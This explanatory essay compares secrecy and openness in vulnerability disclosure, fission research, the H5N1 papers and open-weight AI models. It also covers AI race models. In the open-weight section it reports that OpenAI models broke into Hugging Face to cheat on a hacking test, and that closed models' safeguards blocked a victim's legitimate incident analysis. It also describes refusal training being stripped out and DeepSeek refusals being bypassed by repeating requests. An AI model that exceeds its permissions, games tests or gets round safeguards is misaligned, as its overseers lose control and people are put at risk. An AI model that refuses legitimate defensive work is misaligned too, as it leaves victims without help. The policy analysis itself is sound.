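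Later evidence suggests that the last claim is too strong. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% had a second, independent discoverer within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws that their finders had kept for their own use. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed only about 6% of them. Most flaws therefore stay private long enough for someone to write a patch, but the chance of rediscovery grows over time. At a rate of 15% a year, it would reach 56% after five years.

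A deadline also changes how companies behave. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that, at any given moment, a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch for a flaw that was already public as for one that was not. This is the strongest evidence for Granick's side, since it suggests that some companies leave customers exposed until publicity forces them to act.

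But publishing security flaws can also help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that researchers announced to everyone immediately with flaws they disclosed more narrowly. Immediate announcement led to earlier attacks on more targets but didn't change the total number of attacks. *Before We Knew It* (Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, 2012) examined 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone announced them. The secret attacks lasted about ten months on average, and after disclosure the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

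That increase counts all attacks, including the many that fail because the owner has installed the patch, so it isn't decisive evidence for secrecy. People attacked during those ten secret months had no patch to install. Together, the studies favour reporting the flaw privately to the company, with a credible deadline for publication. The threat of publication makes the company hurry, and attackers get the details only once users can protect themselves.

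A leak in October 2026 severely strained this system. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, were preparing fixes for two critical flaws, each of which let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that news of the flaws leaked a day before the planned announcement. The maintainers released the fixes on October 21. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) reported that website operators around the world then hurried to install them.

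Someone outside the group may have known even earlier. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies also saw attempts before the release. The first attacker might have found the flaws independently, which would suggest that the fix should have come out sooner, or heard about them from one of the people preparing the fix, which would suggest that too many people knew.

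The patches made the flaws much more widely known, as Granick would have expected. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reported mass activity shortly after the patches were released and noted that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Some website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP. Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most when nobody can tell them all privately, as was the case here.

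Coordinated disclosure got a patch to users, but only after attackers had started trying to use the flaws. Rediscovery is probably more common now than the 2017 figures suggest, because people who search the same program with similar AI models are likely to find some of the same flaws. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is riskier if someone else can find it in an afternoon. Shorter deadlines may be the best response, since AI can also help defenders write patches, but they will do little to protect servers that nobody updates.

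### The physicists who stopped publishing

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before, asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing research on whether fission could produce a chain reaction. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris kept publishing, and its papers that spring suggested that a chain reaction might be possible. In April, within days of one of these papers, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of an immensely powerful new explosive.

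Joliot-Curie's refusal alone was enough to defeat the plan. He had reasonable grounds for refusing, since other laboratories were close behind and withholding the result would have lost his team credit for the discovery without keeping it secret. Physicists were also used to publishing quickly, and the war hadn't started.

The second attempt went better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee in the United States to review papers on fission before journals printed them. Authors could have their submission date recorded and publish after the war, so waiting no longer meant losing credit for being first. A few laboratories did most of the work, and by then almost everyone involved feared a German bomb.

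Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University to withhold a measurement showing that a fairly cheap material could work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from their own measurement and relied on a much scarcer material. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because Germany also lacked the money and industrial capacity for a wartime bomb. But withholding the measurement did the Americans almost no harm and may have led the Germans to choose the wrong material.

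Stopping publication can also reveal a secret, because a sudden gap in a busy field is hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American and British nuclear scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. His warning was less useful to the Soviet Union than its spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

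In Swire's terms, fission was like the submarine. A published result could help a rival government a great deal, but potential victims could do little with it, because they had no equivalent of a software patch to protect a city from a nuclear bomb. But the main obstacle to building a bomb was the enormous industrial effort needed to make the fuel, so secrecy could only delay a rival with that industrial capacity. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, when American intelligence still thought the most likely date was 1953.

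The United States released an official account of the Manhattan Project on August 12, 1945, three days after it bombed Nagasaki. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the physicist who wrote it, wanted citizens to know enough to debate what to do with atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear line between what his staff could and couldn't discuss. The Smyth report therefore explained the general physics, much of which scientists already knew, and left out most of the engineering. A Russian translation appeared within months.

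The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made secrecy permanent. The act restricted all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, unless officials decided to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because the restriction applies from the moment somebody thinks of the idea, even if they have never worked for the government. The act also stopped most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the first bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Congress loosened the rules in 1954, partly so that private firms could build power stations.

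Breit's committee is a good model for an emergency. It asked for a limited, temporary sacrifice and protected the careers of those who made it. The 1946 act is harder to judge. It may have slowed countries that had neither spies in the Manhattan Project nor much industry, but those countries also had the most trouble making the fuel.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets because they catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another, and the teams wanted to know whether mutations could make it spread easily between people.

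In December 2011, a panel that advised the American government on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but share the details needed to repeat the work only with people who had a good reason to have them. Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The compromise soon raised Granick's problem of deciding who should be given access. Nobody had a system for choosing the recipients or stopping them from passing the papers on, and export and freedom-of-information laws complicated any attempt to build one. A meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. The American panel met again in March, read revised manuscripts and changed its mind, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's.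 Both appeared in full by the end of June.

Supporters thought the findings would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines earlier. Critics answered that few countries collected samples quickly enough to use such a warning, and that the same change might behave differently in another strain. They also worried that more laboratories would repeat the work and one might have an accident. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the papers, which is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because even the critics thought the risk was small in any one year.

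Biology also offers a strong example in favour of openness. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, which let vaccine developers start sooner, and Moderna had designed a vaccine within days. But Western regulators approved their first vaccines only in December, after more than a million people had died. The fastest vaccine programme in history took eleven months, whereas PHP's maintainers could send out a fix within hours of finishing it.

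Publishing details of a virus can be riskier when it exists only in a laboratory. The sequence of the Covid virus gave malicious people little, because the virus was already everywhere, but publishing a way to make a new threat could create the danger that it is supposed to help people prepare for. Someone who has the instructions may still be unable to carry them out, and Granick notes that an explanation of how to make a virus doesn't provide the necessary tools. This protection weakens as equipment becomes cheaper and expert help easier to obtain.

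Since 2012, American rules have moved from controlling what scientists publish towards controlling which experiments they do. The government stopped funding some experiments in 2014 and set up a review process for them in 2017. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, until a new policy was ready. It ended American funding for such work in China and other countries of concern. The science office missed its deadline and had not issued the new policy by the start of 2026, so researchers were still working under the order.

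Reviewing experiments in advance makes more sense than arguing over whether to publish finished papers. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, students, reviewers and conference audiences already know much of what is in it. But advance review means judging results that don't exist yet, and a broad definition of dangerous work could also stop useful vaccine research.

### Openness about what?

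A developer can be open about some things and secretive about others, but these disputes treat openness as a single choice to publish or not. Bostrom makes this point about AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He is concerned with the control problem, which is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get those who control it to use it for the common good.

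| What a developer shares | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Good, if they don't give too much else away |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed |
| Science and source code | Good in the short run, possibly dangerous near the arrival of very advanced AI |
| Data | No separate verdict |

He expects openness about science and code to do good in the near term, because more people can use the best methods. But he worries about the final stages of development. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, the leader has a smaller margin and may be unable to pause for six months to finish its safety work. Publishing now may do little harm if the information would have spread by then anyway, so he considers whether a laboratory could publish at first and stop later. That would weaken one of the main reasons for being open, because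 a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't really promised to share the benefits of advanced AI.

Openness about what AI can do and what developers expect next would help governments and everyone else prepare, but it might also encourage rivals to speed up once they saw how close another developer was to success. Bostrom is more positive about openness on goals and governance, because competitors who trust a project and expect to share in its success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

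He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", subject to the condition in the table. He argues that outside experts are especially useful here because they are less likely to share the developer's wishful thinking. A developer who overestimates a system's safety may see no failure that reveals the mistake, whereas one who overestimates its abilities soon sees it fail.

The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align AI with human wishes. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce ones they prefer. The method then helped turn language models into commercial chatbots, which attracted a lot of money and competition. Publishing it probably both made models safer to use and sped up the race that Bostrom fears.

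His categories still resolve much of the apparent conflict. Citizens can know that a laboratory exists, what its safety rules are and how its tests turned out without seeing every file. The Smyth report drew a similar line between the existence of the bomb and the engineering behind it. The line is hardest to draw for AI models themselves, because releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, shares a capability as well as information about it.

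### What secrecy does to the people who keep it

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who had run a large research laboratory, thought that discussions like these leave out the biggest downside. He took the title of his essay, *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), from physicist Niels Bohr's remark that openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information people need to make public decisions. Openness also helps a country's enemies, but he believed it helps the open country more in a long peacetime rivalry.

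He argues that secrecy makes some mistakes harder to correct. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important, but powerful people have money, prestige or political plans invested in the errors he calls "cherished". A young outsider can attack a cherished error in a journal if the science is open. In a secret project, the only people who know enough to object work for those who would be embarrassed, so the side with more political power usually wins.

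Secrecy also attracts people with something to hide. Kantrowitz quotes a 1982 order by President Reagan that forbade officials from classifying information to conceal crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment. He reads the list as a short guide to how secrecy can be abused. When some officials get away with such abuse, it spreads through the organisation as others copy them.

Secrecy can work for a while, because people take time to learn to use it against their colleagues. Kantrowitz thought this explained the success of the scientific organisations that the United States created for the Second World War. Their members came from open universities, shared an urgent purpose, and had not yet learned the habit. He believed the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

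Kantrowitz gives few examples, but there is a good one in the history of the Atomic Energy Act. In April 1947, months after the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army, one of its officials ordered staff to keep secret any documents about experiments on humans that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Some of those experiments had involved injecting patients with plutonium. Disclosing this would have given rivals little military advantage, and the patients and their families had an obvious interest in knowing.

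The claim that secret institutions inevitably get worse is less certain. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before American academics rediscovered and published it. The agency and its predecessor had by then worked in secret for about half a century, yet its staff still had brilliant ideas. But GCHQ made little use of this one, which now protects online shopping because the academics published it.

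Kantrowitz's best argument is about codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, objected to open research on cryptography because the research might show other countries that their codes were weak. This implied that a handful of academics would notice things that those countries' secret agencies had missed. Kantrowitz asked why the academics wouldn't also notice things that the NSA had missed.

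He accepted secrecy about the positions of submarines and the designs of missile decoys. But he wanted people with no access to the secret programme to do open research on the science behind missile defence, so that the public could judge whether the system would work. This is close to Bostrom's position on AI, since both men would let outsiders examine the risks and the plans while some of the designs stay private.

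If the damage from secrecy builds up over time, a secret needs an end date that its keepers can't easily extend. Coordinated disclosure sets a deadline, and Breit's committee promised authors that they could publish after the war. The 1946 act set no end date. But a deadline is useful only if people can defend themselves by then. A method for making a pathogen might be just as dangerous in thirty years. If so, someone outside the secret programme needs the authority to inspect it for as long as the secret lasts.

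## Should powerful AI models be free for anyone to download?

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, and customers use the models over the internet. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI instead published all 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model, TechInformed reported.

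People often call such models open source, but Brookings, a Washington think tank, reserves that term for models whose developers also publish the training data and training code. Even then, nobody can read a trillion weights and see which ones make a model lie, the way a programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it. Raymond's claim that bugs are easy to fix when enough people look at the code therefore applies only loosely to these models.

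### What changes when the weights are public

When a software company finds a dangerous flaw, it can release a patch, which most customers will want because the flaw endangers them. The developer of an open-weight model can also release a safer version, but people who are misusing the old one won't want to upgrade. They can keep using their copies and share them with others.

To stop misuse, developers of closed models can monitor requests, filter out dangerous ones, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who releases the weights gives up these options permanently. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can often train it out. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight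 AI Models* (2026) mentions research from May 2026 that removed such safeguards quickly and easily. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, without any retraining, by repeating the hacking request a few times.

People who download a model's weights can use the model but can't easily become rivals of the company that trained it, because building a better model from scratch takes huge numbers of chips, a great deal of data and skilled staff. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because in 2016 they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone with a copy could then have become a frontier laboratory.

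GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai introduced in August 2026, partly contradicts this. *GLM-5.3*, the company's own description, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. That training more than doubled the model's results on tests of exploiting security flaws, and its hacking skills improved faster than the company had expected. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another well-funded group could have tried similar training, although a hobbyist couldn't have.

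### Research, defence and independence

Outsiders can study a closed model only by giving it prompts and reading its answers. With the weights, they can record what happens inside the model as it works out an answer, change some of the weights and see what difference that makes. Some of the British institute's own safety research depends on this. Bostrom favours this kind of outside checking.

Open weights can also help the victims of an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Uren recounts that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models. This meant sending them real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and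 analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

This incident doesn't prove that defenders need open weights, because AI companies could approve security teams in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. But many small organisations will never register, and a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for approval. For them, a freely downloadable model is likely to remain the quickest help.

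The argument about independence became much more concrete in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have carried on working.

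The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically are only exchanging one dependence for another. This is partly right, because they will rely on Chinese companies for the next version, but neither those companies nor the Chinese government can switch off the version Europeans already have.

### Users whom nobody can cut off

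The same permanence protects criminals. A developer that discovers a gang using its closed model to write ransomware can close the gang's accounts and block similar requests from everyone else, but the developer of an open-weight model will probably never find out about such use. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at Dream, a security company, had traced an automated attack on Taiwan's government to open-source AI agents.

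*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the code for the fixes before the updates reached users. The model produced attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and they required only one click from the victim. Granick warned in 2005 that attackers could study a patch to find the flaw it fixed, and a free model can now do most of that work for them.

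Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks people worry too much about terrorists and too little about hostile states. North Korea can't kill billions of people today, but a sufficiently advanced free model might help it do so. He also expects attackers to have a large advantage over defenders in the long run. Even if engineers keep strengthening computers and power grids, human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

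In Swire's terms, a powerful model resembles the warning to banks about a new fraud, because it helps both attackers and defenders a lot. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, as saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a well-staffed technology company can use a new defence immediately while a hospital still runs software from ten years ago.

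### Marginal risk

These examples show that people can misuse open models, but they don't show the marginal risk of a particular release, meaning how much it would add to the risk that already exists. Suppose a new model would let 1,000 people break into poorly defended networks, but 900 of them could already do so with last year's free model. The release adds 100 attackers. If another company has just published an equally good model, the new release adds almost none.

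Testers need to compare the model with sources people can already use. Showing that a model will explain how to make a poison isn't enough, because a library book may explain it just as well. The comparison should include older open models, as well as closed models that a patient user can trick into helping.

How much Kimi K3 adds to what attackers can do depends on which models it is compared with. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, tested K3 together with the British institute shortly before Moonshot released the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 looks like a minor addition by that comparison, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary criminals can't do. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

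For a criminal without access to an unguarded closed model, the better comparison is GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, which reached step 11. K3 also completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts, which only closed models had done before. So K3's release added some risk, although the simulated network was small and had nobody defending it.

Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can be misleading. If each of ten releases increases the number of people who can carry out an attack by 10%, every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small, but together the releases multiply that number by about 2.6. The marginal benefit of a release is also small when defenders already have a good free model that is only slightly worse.

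### How far behind are open models?

If open models trail closed ones, defenders get some time to prepare before everyone has the same abilities without the same safeguards. In July 2026 the British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to some that need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The testers then compared the release dates of open and closed models that did about equally well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated attacks on networks, including the 32-step attack that K3 later attempted, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got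 about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Epoch AI published its own estimate for hacking in October 2026, after two for general ability.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
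| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |

These figures come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little, but they give no clear sign that open models are about to catch up. Z.ai's own results look more impressive, since GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. But it scored below both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, which is harder.

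The lag measures how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are now. Open models may need more or less time than that to match today's best closed models. In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had ever recorded. The institute doesn't know whether open models will make the same jumps on the same schedule.

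Price matters too. At advertised prices, one full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help when success is partly luck, but not when the model lacks a skill the attack requires.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

After Kimi K3 came closer to the best American models than Silicon Valley had expected, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google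 and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

The signatories concede that a developer can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. They also think relying on a few closed models is itself dangerous, because such models can fail without outsiders noticing, and a single failure could affect many customers. Much of the letter is about money. Startups and universities could adapt a free model instead of paying frontier prices for every task. Many of the signatories would gain from this, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers with those chips.

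Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes his statement for Anthropic as a response to accusations that the company wanted protection from competition. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said a ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI. It could do that with a model trained in secret, so he would rather keep advanced chips out of China. He also wants to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which companies train their models on a rival's outputs.

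To address misuse, he proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He rejects the claim that wide access *necessarily* helps defenders more than attackers, which he attributes to the signatories. They wrote only that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models. Still, his main counterexample is serious. A capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending people against it would take years even if everything went well.

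Tests are a sensible way to settle this disagreement because they would replace general claims about openness with evidence about a particular model. But Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails. If anyone can remove its safeguards, its developer may have no way to make it pass. Mandatory testing would then effectively ban the most capable open models, which would also benefit a company that sells closed ones.

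### Ngo's disclosure period

Ngo thinks people should start with a strong presumption in favour of open source, which has driven technical progress for decades. Ideally, though, open models would trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world could assess major risks before everyone had access. He thought this was already the case when he wrote. If open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones, he would require a period of "responsible disclosure", a practice borrowed from computer security. The developer would give defenders controlled access to the model, perhaps over the internet, before publishing the weights. Ngo got the idea from another researcher, Sam Marks, but unlike Marks he wanted to fix the length of the period in advance, because an open-ended review could easily get stuck in red tape and lobbying.

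Open models haven't caught up, so his condition for the disclosure period isn't strictly met. But they now lag by months rather than a year or two, so much of the time he was counting on has gone. Waiting for them to catch up before designing the rule would be unwise, because a single strong release could close the remaining gap and nobody could take it back.

Z.ai voluntarily tried a short version of this when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security companies access in controlled environments. That is better than nothing, but Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days to fix a single flaw, and a new model may reveal thousands. In July, Uren's newsletter reported that the maintainers of Linux had disclosed 442 flaws in three days, most likely found with AI. People still have to write and install the patches, and the Firefox attacks worked because existing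 fixes hadn't yet reached users.

The current lag between open models and the frontier already works somewhat like a disclosure period. Anthropic and OpenAI give leading security firms access to their strongest models to search for flaws in widely used software, which gives these firms a head start of several months over anyone limited to open models. A formal disclosure period would make the most difference for an open model that matched the frontier. It could also help smaller organisations that no AI company has given such access, if the rule included them.

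A fixed delay is much less useful against biological weapons, because no patch will be ready when it ends. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers release more capable models once they have shown that doing so is safe, and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse. This could keep a dangerous model private for as long as necessary, but it brings back the open-ended review that Ngo wanted to avoid. Using both approaches would be reasonable. A model whose main danger is hacking could come out after a fixed delay, while one that gives substantial help with making a pandemic virus should stay private until defences exist, even if that takes decades.

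### What could a ban or a delay achieve?

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, which limits what the US government can do about them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use them, often in ways that are hard to track, and that the United States has no open-weight competitor with similar price and performance.

A ban would still have some effect. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that people must get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the US government can regulate all of these. The size of the best models would also make a ban more effective. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer.

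But that obstacle wouldn't last. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less before. Criminals abroad could use foreign servers, and many people have already downloaded the weights. The ban would stop some careless or unskilled criminals, but it would also stop everyone who obeys the law, including the next company that needs a free model to investigate a break-in.

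A delay that applied only to American developers would achieve even less. If a Chinese company has already published a better model, releasing an American one adds almost no risk, so postponing it has almost no benefit. The rule would matter only if American open models overtook Chinese ones.

In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reported in October that the US government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. Instead, it was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases and support for American open models. A voluntary White House scheme reviews the hacking abilities of some frontier models, but according to The Next Web, it reportedly excludes open ones.

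Beijing is in a much better position to impose a delay. On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software on their own. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would give open-source exports a simplified licence and exempt technology that is already public. Companies had to start registering certain transfers the same day. DeepSeek and MiniMax soon registered and received permission for open releases, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026).

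China's leaders haven't settled how open they want their companies to be. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in a July speech that also called for AI to be secure and controllable. A disclosure period could serve both aims, and it would be convenient to add one to the new registration step. China also has a self-interested reason to want a disclosure period, since its banks and hospitals use much of the same vulnerable software as those in other countries.

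China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents in September, so they have somewhere to discuss such a rule. Amodei thinks that safety testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest. A disclosure period would be harder to negotiate because Chinese companies would do nearly all of the waiting. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as giving Chinese cyber defenders early access to the best American models. That would help them protect Chinese hospitals, but it would also show them how to break into American ones.

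## Does competition make developers more careful?

A developer that holds its model back for safety tests gives its rivals time to catch up. Defenders of competition can answer that careless developers lose customers, just as a firm that sold faulty heaters would. But if most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, a company that stops to test may lose the market to one that doesn't.

### A race between two teams

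*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

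A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − D. The rival then compares two options:

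- If it undercuts the leader, it wins the race, and its AI works with probability of about s − D. So it gets about s − D on average.
- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival gets 1 − e when that happens. So it gets s(1 − e) on average.

A rival gains by undercutting the leader if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving a rival reason to undercut it is therefore D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

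With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager extended the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and also worked out the rival's safety level. It is 1 − e times the leader's, which is 0.3 when the leader's is 0.6. That is just enough to bring the rival's score level with the leader's. The leader wins the tie, but it would lose the race if it took any extra precaution.

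The risk of disaster rises as the lead shrinks. Bostrom worries that openness could make an AI race closer. In this model, if sharing code cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk at an enmity of 0.5 would rise from 40% to 80%. If two teams are equally capable, they drop every precaution and disaster is certain, even if they only mildly dislike each other. Each team then gets a payoff of 0. If both had been completely safe, each would have won half the time and got 0.75 on average. Neither team can reach that result alone, which is why some people in the AI industry want rivals to agree to slow down together.

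### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
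|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team that cuts corners is more likely to win, but it also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins. When nobody knows who is ahead, each team has a 1 in 2 chance of winning if there are two teams but only a 1 in 5 chance if there are five, so a team with more rivals has less to lose by being careless.

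More teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In this version, strong teams are confident enough to be careful and only weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

More information generally raises the risk too. Two teams that know they are close in capability can tell that cutting corners would help, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands can't. Armstrong and colleagues call this result surprising and summarise it as a general rule, although their formulas contain exceptions. For example, with two teams and both the maximum and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 78% if each team knows only its own capability to 67% if they know each other's.

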